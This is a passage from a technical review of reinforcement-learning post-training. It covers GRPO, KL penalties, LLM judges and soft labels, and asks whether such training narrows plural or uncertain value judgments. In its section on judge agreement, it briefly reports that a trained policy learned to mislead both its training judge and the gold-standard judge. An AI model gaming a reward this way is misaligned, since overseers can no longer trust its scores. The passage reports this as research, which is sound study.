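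Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two models and found that the reference policy often gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suggest that length may be responsible, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with each added word. If so, the result is weak evidence about opinions, because a model can express the same opinion in many ways. For example, it can express sympathy in thousands of ways, and the probability of a sympathetic reply is the sum of their probabilities.

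Both papers attribute collapse to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising expected reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes the effect. The table supports this view, since the minority loses more as the penalty gets weaker. The penalty's drawback is that its single weight, $\beta$, controls both how varied the policy's replies are and how close they stay to the reference.

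Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights, $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness. Starting from an even split, $\alpha = 1$ preserves the 62.5–37.5 split whatever $\beta$ is. In their experiments, a setting between this one and the standard penalty worked best, because quality fell when they favored variety too strongly. They suggest that noisy labels may be partly why. Exaggerating the majority removes errors when annotators disagree because some made mistakes, but with the condolence replies it removes a legitimate preference.

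Increasing the ordinary penalty has mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this with a small model. On a task called PantryPlan, $\beta = 0.3$ preserved most of the variety in the model's solutions, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 82.5% of problems. On another task, MathIR, this success rate was 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% for a method that has the model rehearse correct solutions it found earlier.

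Collapse doesn't necessarily make the average reader worse off. If each reader gets one reply, always writing A satisfies more of them than randomly mixing A and B in proportion to their preferences, just as always saying "A" earns a judge more reward. But the three readers who prefer B never get it. A policy that has stopped writing B may also fail to offer practical help when a user's message suggests they would welcome it.

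### Near-ties become full-sized updates

GRPO adds another distortion because it rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the grieving woman, and the judge scores four of them 0.52 and four 0.48. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the judge had scored four replies 1 and four 0, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the advantages would be the same. So the policy gets as strong a signal from a near-tie as from the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

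Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left it out in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, where they trained policies on a mixture of rubric scores, overall scores and program checks.

The division does most harm when the judge's scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the response's true quality plus random error. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, most of the variation in their scores is error, which the division magnifies. In an experiment with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's updates become noisier as the rewards in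 a group get closer together.

Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but consistent ones don't. If a judge always scores the longer of two equally good replies 0.04 higher, the division turns this small bias into a strong push towards longer replies on every such prompt.

Removing the division isn't always better, though. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items using many people's choices, and it found that dividing within each group improved the results for its 2-billion-parameter model. It also shows that GRPO can give an item chosen by one person out of 40 the same advantage as an item that all 40 chose, but it calls this a worst case.

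*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise used in developing a model for English and eight Indian languages. In one experimental version, the researchers never divided by less than 0.05, because otherwise tiny differences in reward could produce full-sized updates. With this limit, the eight condolence replies would get advantages of +0.4 and −0.4 instead of +1 and −1. The update would be smaller, but it would still favor the replies that scored 0.52.

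Equal scores don't guarantee variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO can concentrate on some of several equally rewarded responses. Suppose the policy writes replies like A half the time, replies like B 30% of the time and off-topic replies otherwise. If the judge gives A and B full marks, each gets the same advantage whenever it appears, but A appears more often, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common in the next round.

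### When GRPO cancels a reward for variety

A developer who knows how people's answers are split can design a reward that favors the same split in the policy's answers. One such reward gives each response twice the share of people who chose its answer, then subtracts the fraction of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer. This favors popular answers but penalizes repetition. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO largely cancels this penalty.

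In the condolence example, with groups of two and no division by the standard deviation, the rewards are:

| Replies in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| B and B | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| A and B | 1.25 and 0.75 | +0.25 and −0.25 |

Repetition lowers both rewards equally, so GRPO cancels the reduction when it subtracts the group's mean. The policy learns only from mixed groups, which always favor A, and ends up always writing A. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to the paper's formula, the policy would settle at 87.5% A with groups of four, 79.2% with groups of eight and 75% with groups of unlimited size, instead of the readers' 62.5%.

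Gao and colleagues confirmed the prediction on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of people's answers to each. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model using two responses per question. With GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error between its answers and people's rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version of GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

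Collapse can therefore come from the algorithm even when the reward is designed to prevent it. The correction works only if the developer knows what share of people holds each preference.

### Similar agreement, different policies

The calculations so far take the reward as given, but in practice the policy also finds the judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge. The researchers had it score responses from 0 to 9 and used the scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. They then trained policies with rewards from the smaller judges and evaluated those policies with the gold-standard judge.

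Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first. They learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's score and $s$ is the gold-standard score. An invalid score got −1. If the gold-standard score is 8, a judge that says 6 gets 0.95 and one that says 2 gets 0.56, so unlike the 1-or-0 reward, this one takes the size of the error into account. In this experiment, however, the reinforcement learning mainly taught the judges to produce complete, readable outputs.

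The policy's reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the small judge gave each one. This average preserves fine differences between responses but loses the spread of the judge's probabilities. A judge that puts all its probability on 5 gives the same reward as one that splits it evenly between 2 and 8.

The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on fixed test data, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The last column shows how the gold-standard judge rated the policies trained by the small judges.

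| Small judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell as training continued |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell as training continued |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | became high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | became high |

Agreement on the test data didn't predict how well a judge would train a policy. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but during training it scored its policies increasingly highly while their gold-standard scores fell. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only one produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. A fixed test doesn't include the new kinds of responses that a policy produces during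 training.

A high score from the gold-standard judge didn't necessarily mean a good response either. When the researchers read the outputs of one highly rated policy, they found that it had learned to mislead both the smaller judge and the gold-standard judge. Its outputs also scored well on a public benchmark that used a different judge. The researchers trained most policies without a KL penalty. When they added one to training with judges that didn't reason, it didn't prevent reward hacking.

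All the labels came from one model, so the experiment can't show what happens to a minority's preferences. It does show that a judge can match its labels well and still be a poor source of rewards, a problem that a developer would miss by testing only the judge.

### A calibrated judge as the reward

A judge's confidence should stay accurate as the policy changes if it is used as the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with a judge that reads a mathematics problem and a response, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They presented the two options, "correct" and "incorrect", in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and kept this adjustment fixed while the policy trained.

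They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, and changed only the reward between runs. The "softmax judge" uses the same underlying model but takes its probabilities from the model's prediction of the next word or symbol. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
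| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

On the policy's own responses during training, the calibrated judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. It trained the policy about as well as the answer key did, without access to the correct answers. Its 1.3-point advantage over the softmax judge may be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points and each reward had only one training run.

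The judge's calibration was worse on problems that the policy usually got wrong. It gave responses to those problems an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained on these problems reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the firm that built the judge, so an outside test would be useful.

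These results don't show that calibration preserves differing preferences. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and the judge's probability expresses its uncertainty about which. For the condolence replies, a perfectly calibrated judge could report that 62.5% of readers who take a side prefer A and 37.5% prefer B. If these shares were the rewards, the best policy under the weak KL penalty used in the mathematics runs would still write A almost every time.

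This judge was also weaker on preference data than an ordinary reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. On RM-Bench, which consists of such pairs, its Brier score was 0.160, compared with 0.079 for the reward model.

### One judge, many kinds of task

Raj and colleagues trained a policy against a judge for a wide range of tasks. To train the judge, they collected about 98,000 pairs of responses in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and had Google's Gemini Flash label the better response in each pair. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, higher than a judge about nine times its size, but the team didn't check it against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

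For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the judge compared each with its two neighbors in a ring. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The judge had to rank one response higher each time, so no group could end with equal rewards.

The trained policy improved by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge, but it lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that ask for a short answer copied from a passage. Its outputs still contained the right answer about as often, but the policy now put it in a sentence. For translations into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the original text instead.

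Training against the judge spread a conversational style to tasks where it didn't belong. Most people may want that style in a chat, but it's a fault when the user asks for only a name or a date. The reward also included terms for script, repetition and reasoning length, so the judge's verdicts may not explain every change.

The forced rankings also gave the judge more influence over the policy than the team intended when they combined it with programs that checked answers. The team planned to use the judge for 70% of the prompts and the programs for 30%. When all 16 answers to a checked question were right, or all were wrong, the system discarded the group because there was nothing to compare. This removed 35–49% of the groups with checked answers but none of the judge's groups, because the judge always picked a winner. The actual mixture became roughly 80% judge and 20% programs.

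The team repaired much of the damage with a version of the model from before the training against the judge. The new policy wrote responses, and at each step the team trained it towards the probabilities that the earlier version assigned to the next word. This recovered 81% of the losses on the six affected benchmarks, although the training prompts included no translation or short-answer tasks. The policy kept all of its gain in general knowledge and about three quarters of its gain in programming, but became 2.6 points worse at following instructions.

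## Does the training weaken plural and uncertain value judgments?

In theory, a right-or-wrong reward pushes a judge towards one verdict per pair, and the judge's scores then push a policy towards one kind of reply. Researchers have looked for such effects in real models, but they have measured different things. The claim that this training weakens plural or uncertain value judgments combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

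1. The model gets worse at predicting how people disagree.
2. The model gives a narrower range of answers.
3. The model presents contested values as settled.

Any one of these can be true without the others. A model could correctly report that three in ten readers prefer the practical condolence reply and still never write one. It could also write the same reply every time, and that reply could offer the woman both a chance to talk and some practical help.

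### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either in one response or across several. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society finds acceptable. A *steerably pluralistic* model can faithfully take on a particular perspective when asked. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

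For the grieving woman, an Overton-pluralistic reply would cover both kinds of support. A steerable model would write reply B if she asked for practical help. A distributional model would write replies like A in 62.5% of conversations and replies like B in the rest, if we leave out the ties.

None of these is always desirable. A distributional model is useful for simulating a survey, but a randomly chosen reply doesn't help the woman. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a poorly chosen Overton window can create false balance.

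The second claim is mainly about distributional pluralism, and the third is about Overton pluralism. Distributional pluralism concerns what the model can predict about people, and a judge needs that ability even if the policy it trains never imitates anyone. Steerability has had less attention, though *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current post-training can make models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt.

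### Predicting how people divide

Ni and colleagues tested the first claim by asking models what share of annotators would give an item a certain label and comparing the answers with the real shares. Their five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary RLHF models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered with and without worked examples in the prompt, which made 50 matched comparisons.

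Each dataset provided one sample of 1,000 random items and another of 200 contested items. An item counted as contested if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and those who disagreed made up between a third and a half of its annotators.

| What the model had to do | Comparisons won by the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Predict the share, contested items | 18% |
| Predict the share, random items | 62% |
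| Tell which random items divide people more | 40% |
| Predict the majority label, random items | 36% |

The 40% could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. The first two rows may have a common explanation. People agree about many of the random items, so a model that leans towards agreement does well on them and badly on the contested ones.

The RLHF models came closer to the real shares in 70% of comparisons on contested items when they reasoned step by step before answering, so reasoning in itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The table below shows the average error on those items across all model sizes and datasets, in percentage points.

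| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, answering directly | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| RLHF, reasoning step by step | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Reasoning model | 24.6 | 26.4 |

Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than RLHF models that answered directly, but clearly worse than RLHF models that reasoned. None did well. Anyone who knew these items were contested could have guessed 50% every time and been at most 17 points off.

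To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the RLHF model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve predictions on contested items. When asked to name the most likely label, with ten attempts per item, the reasoning models predicted the majority better in 62.5% of comparisons. They seem better suited to finding one answer than to estimating how annotators split. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state their confidence in factual answers more accurately.

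The experiment doesn't show that RLVR caused the difference. At four of the five sizes, the reasoning models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Only the largest, DeepSeek-R1 itself, was trained with RLVR, and none of the models was rewarded for matching a preference label.

Another benchmark, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), shows no such deficit. It combines 20 datasets of human choices and opinions, and scores models from 0 (no better than assuming that every answer is equally common) to 100 (a perfect prediction of the share of people who give each answer). DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.5 and a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 32.9. More reasoning also made little difference to other models. Each score combines results from questions on which people agree and questions on which they don't, so DeepSeek-R1 could still be worse on the contested ones.

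### Knowing the split without reproducing it

There is more evidence about post-training as a whole. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, trained only to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. It disappeared at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that all answers are equally common, and above that the tuned models did worse than the base models. The 5–3–2 split over the condolence replies scores 0.94 on this scale.

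That comparison mixes two abilities, because the researchers read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in every model. In one test, the model stated how Americans would divide on a survey question about the economy. In the other, it answered repeatedly as a survey participant, in its own words, and another model sorted its answers into the survey's four options. For each result, the table shows the percentage of answers that would have to change to match the real split.

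| Model | Stated split, base → post-trained | Sampled answers, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 23.6 → 21.3 | 26.3 → 45.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.8 → 28.5 | 24.8 → 37.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 22.3 → 18.5 | 27.4 → 42.7 |

Dividing the answers equally between the four options would give an error of 27.1. Post-training made two of the three models better at describing public opinion and all three much worse at reproducing it. So a model can get better at describing how people disagree even as its own answers narrow. Testing only its descriptions will miss the narrowing, and someone who only samples its answers may wrongly conclude that it can't describe the disagreement.

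The models here were answering as survey participants, not advising a user, and the 59 questions covered only economics. A much broader study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It tested how well models predict the individual choices of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, and post-trained models almost always did worse than their base models. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater certainty can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only exaggerated the most common choice would still predict that choice correctly, whereas the post-trained models' accuracy fell.

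These studies compare the start of post-training with the end. They can't show whether RLHF, RLVR or plain imitation did the damage.

### Which stage narrows the answers

Researchers can measure the effect of each training stage separately in the Olmo 3 models, because the developers published a version after each one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" model reasons before answering, and the "Instruct" model answers directly. Both were trained to imitate example responses, then with DPO on preference pairs, then with RLVR. The figures show each version's variety as a percentage of the base model's.

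| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −62 | −38 |
| DPO on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss in variety happened before RLVR. Imitation reduced variety the most in the Think model, whose examples came from only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from the base model to RLVR, and these kept 93% of the original variety on average.

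The pattern is even clearer on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. The base model's variety score was 0.408. The Instruct model's score fell to 0.141 after imitation, 0.096 after DPO and 0.090 after RLVR. The models trained with RLVR alone scored between 0.367 and 0.400.

This is good evidence that RLVR is not to blame for most of the sameness in current chatbots, but weaker evidence that it is harmless. The RLVR-only models were still far less capable than the others, with 50–61% accuracy on school mathematics compared with 93% for the finished Think model, so they may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them less. RLVR can also narrow a model considerably when there is a single target answer. On school mathematics, the RLVR stage reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity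 in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports less varied solutions after GRPO on all six of its mathematics benchmarks. A preference stored as a gold label also gives the model a single target answer, so these results may be a better guide to the label's effect than the PRISM scores.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) illustrates the risk of comparing only a model's first and last versions. Ten answers to the same question fell into 9.3 groups on average for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.6 for the finished model. The paper attributes this drop to instruction tuning and RLHF together. It groups answers by shared word pairs, so it measures wording more than opinion.

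Two other studies cover both verifiable rewards and tasks without a single right answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) rewarded open-ended responses with rules derived from good reference answers. Overlap between a model's responses to the same prompt (lower means more varied) was 23.7 beforehand, 24.0 after this training and 23.9 after training with a reward model instead. These figures show practically no change, although the paper concludes that its method enhances diversity. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four stages of OLMo 2, from the base model to the one trained with RLVR. Post-training brought the model's answers closer to people's on the World Values Survey but moved them further away on two other surveys, so the direction of the effect depends on which questions and populations researchers choose.

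Variety of text is also a poor measure of variety of opinion. Karouzos and colleagues warn that a model could vary its wording while dropping a viewpoint, or sound repetitive while keeping the viewpoints that matter.

### Evidence from moral dilemmas

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like strong evidence against worrying about variety. Their results didn't support their expectation that moral questions, because they can have several defensible answers, would need training methods that preserve different answers.

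The researchers used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by people. Its public part contains realistic dilemmas, and its theory part requires reasoning within a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that a response met, minus the weighted share of undesirable criteria it met. GPT-5 normally judges whether a response meets each criterion, but it was too expensive to use in training, so they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments.

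Most of the methods they compared, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO, try to maximise this reward. The exception is FlowRL, which tries to produce each response with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward, so that several good responses can remain likely. The table shows average scores for single responses, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Public, Qwen2.5-7B | Public, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
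|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In every column of the table, DAPO came first and FlowRL beat both PPO and GRPO. This shows that DAPO is a good algorithm for this reward, but gives little evidence about whether maximising is better than matching in general. The measure also favours maximisers. FlowRL is designed to keep some probability on responses with lower rewards, which lowers its average, and the score gives no credit for variety.

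FlowRL's distribution isn't a distribution of human opinion either, because it doesn't depend on how many readers prefer each reply. If a rubric gave both condolence replies the same score, FlowRL would train the model to write them equally often, and if the rubric scored A higher, it would train the model to write A more often.

Zhang and colleagues also compared high-scoring answers to moral and mathematical questions, mapping 500 answers per question by similarity of meaning. In the six cases they show, the mathematical answers formed several clusters, while the moral answers formed one. They infer that good moral answers are more alike than good mathematical ones, so a method that converges on one kind of high-scoring answer loses little.

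The map shows only that the answers this rubric rewards resemble one another, because the rubric had already fixed what counts as a good answer, including how much weight each consideration gets. A response based on different priorities may have scored too low to appear on the map. The map may also miss disagreement, because two essays on the same dilemma share most of their vocabulary even if they reach opposite conclusions. Models wrote all the answers, and they may have answered similarly before this training began.

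In one of the paper's examples, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. All six responses, two from each of three trained models, listed the arguments on both sides and then recommended an honest but constructive review, along with a private message to the brand. This agreement is a problem only if thoughtful people disagree about the case, and many would probably give the same advice. Without knowing how people would answer, we can't tell whether training removed a legitimate view or the responses match a consensus.

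The small judge is another reason for doubt, because it agreed with GPT-5 87.07% of the time on the public part but only 69.21% on the theory part, where DAPO's scores were highest. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, is more cautious. Its abstract stresses that the results don't make diversity unimportant, and that researchers should use a particular evaluator's rewards to establish whether it is needed. That is a reasonable reading of the data, but comparing algorithms can't settle whether an evaluator should reward only one kind of answer.

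### Firmer advice on open questions

The third claim has the least evidence. In the most relevant experiment, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model on pairwise verdicts about moral arguments. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from a classic novel, then compared every pair itself, in both orders. The researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order, used the Rao–Kupper model to turn the results into scores, and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their method therefore avoids several of the problems described in earlier sections.

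The table shows how the model's behavior changed on other tests.

| Behavior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Recognizes an ambiguous dilemma as ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

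The model's tone became much firmer between its first and second pass through the training dilemmas. It used "must" and "should" far more and "because" and "though" less. A larger judge model also found its advice less hedged, but measured the drop in hedging at 10.6 percentage points instead of 19.3. The model's moral judgment didn't improve, as the last two rows show.

But after training, the model also recognized ambiguity slightly more often, and it used "may" and "might" more, as well as "must". It became less decisive as a judge, calling a tie or changing its verdict with the order of the arguments on 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5%. The third claim is therefore partly right about how the model gives advice but wrong, in this case, about whether it can recognize an open question.

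The cause of the firmer tone is also uncertain. Every training prompt told the model to argue from one ethical theory, so the task called for one-sided arguments. With four well-chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model was even more direct, hedging only 0.1% of its advice. Less hedging is also an improvement when a question has a good answer. The reported rate covers everyday requests for advice and doesn't separate those on which people would agree from those on which they wouldn't.

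*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single small model to present several perspectives in its answers, whereas Kimi K2's rules penalize hedging. Whether a model presents a contested value as settled depends at least partly on which behavior its developers reward.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of turning a preference into a verifiable label. Ni and colleagues tested models whose verifiable rewards came mostly from mathematics and code, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a model's own verdicts, with no human labels. A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same pairs of responses and change only the label and its reward:

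| Copy | Stored label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The most common answer | 1 if the verdict matches |
| One reader | The answer of one reader drawn at random | 1 if the verdict matches |
| Soft label | The shares choosing A, B and "tie" | A proper scoring rule applied to the stated shares |
| Mathematics | Answers to mathematics problems, with no preference pairs | 1 if the answer matches |

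All the copies should reason at similar length. For each pair they judge, they should give both a verdict and an estimate of how readers divide. Otherwise the soft-label copy would have an advantage from having practiced the format. The mathematics copy would show how much of any change comes from RLVR in general. The researchers should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and repeat each run several times.

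The test pairs need far more annotators than usual. If people are evenly divided on a pair, the share who prefer one option has a standard error of about 16 percentage points when measured from 10 annotators, and 5 points when measured from 100. A test set of 500 pairs with 100 annotators each would take 50,000 judgments. The set should include pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, because a model that reports disagreement on every pair is no better than one that never reports it.

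Researchers could test the first claim by comparing each copy's estimates with the readers' answers. To test the other two, they would have to use each copy as the judge that trains a policy, with the same starting model and KL penalty for all. They could then sample many replies to each prompt and sort them by the view they express. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the list of views should come from people, since a model can produce a wide range of opinions that hardly anyone holds. It also recommends checking automated judges against human assessments, especially for views unfamiliar to the judge. For the third claim, readers could mark whether a reply treats a contested matter as settled, and whether it hedges on an uncontested one. Researchers could also prompt each policy for the kind of reply the minority prefers, to see whether it can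 still write one.

If the two copies with a single label became worse at estimating disagreement while the soft-label and mathematics copies didn't, the cause would be the single label and its reward. If the mathematics copy declined as much as those two, preference labels would explain little of the decline. The soft-label judge might also estimate the readers' split accurately and still produce a policy that writes only one kind of reply, as the calculations for a weak KL penalty predict. In that case, better labels alone wouldn't protect the minority's preference.

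## Training on the spread of judgments

A program can compute a reward even when no single answer is right. A judge can report what shares of people would choose A, choose B or call it a tie, and the program can score those three numbers.

### One reader is enough, on average

The recorded shares for the condolence replies are 50%, 30% and 20%. The program can score a judge by the distance between its report and these shares, for instance by summing the squared differences. A report of 70%, 20% and 10% is off by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.06.

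Alternatively, the program can draw one of the ten readers at random and apply a proper scoring rule to that reader's answer. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a fast model for making decisions, uses the Brier score for several options:

$$B(p,y)=\sum_k \big(p_k-\mathbf{1}[y=k]\big)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the reported share for answer $k$, $y$ is the reader's answer, and lower scores are better.

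| Report (A–B–tie) | Distance from recorded shares | Score if the reader chose A | Score if B | Score if tie | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–30–20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 70–20–10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| 100–0–0 | 0.38 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The average score is always the distance plus 0.62. With true shares $q$, the average score equals $\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2 + 1-\sum_k q_k^2$, and the judge's report $p$ affects only the first sum. Both methods therefore favor the same report by the same margin. Ye and colleagues point out that a proper scoring rule can train a forecaster from outcomes alone, even though nobody observes the probabilities behind those outcomes.

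So one label per pair is enough in expectation if it comes from a randomly chosen person, but it is noisy. Half the time the reader chooses A, and the 70–20–10 report scores 0.24 better than the correct one. The rest of the time it scores 0.36 worse. The correct report is therefore better by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so it takes about 25 draws to bring the standard error down to the size of the advantage. The draws can come from 25 different pairs, because a judge that exaggerates one majority probably exaggerates others.

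Asking more readers about each pair reduces the noise without changing the target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a small number of readers per pair adds only a constant to the expected squared error. In this example the constant is 0.62 divided by the number of readers.

Other distances don't have this property. If the program adds up absolute differences and one reader judges each pair, the average penalty is 1.24 for the correct report and 1.00 for "100% A". *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses an absolute difference in a GRPO reward for detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, with three to six annotators per text. If 80% of people would call a certain kind of text offensive, three annotators will all call it offensive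 51% of the time, so the report with the lowest average penalty is 100%. With five annotators, it is the correct 80%.

A judge can also learn the share of readers who give each answer without stating any numbers. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward of 1 if a sampled answer matches a reader's label and 0 if it doesn't, minus the probability the model gave that answer. Suppose 50% of readers choose "A", 30% choose "B" and 20% choose "tie". If the judge gives the answers in those proportions, each earns zero on average, so training doesn't push the judge away from the readers' split. If it gives them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, "A" averages −0.2 and the others +0.1, which pushes the judge back towards the split. In three runs, accuracy was between 0.9 points lower and 0.3 points higher than with ordinary supervised training, and calibration error was lower each time. With labels from single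 readers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would upset this balance, so a developer should leave it out.

### Reinforcement learning on annotators' shares

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, apply GRPO to recorded shares. Their model reads an item and writes a probability for each possible label. The reward is

$$R=\tilde H(p)\,\big[1-D_{JS}(\hat p,p)\big]$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's report and $p$ the annotators' shares. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no answer in common. The weight $\tilde H$ is the entropy of the annotators' answers, scaled to run from 0 when they all agree to 1 when they divide evenly. A perfect report on the 50–30–20 split would earn 0.94.

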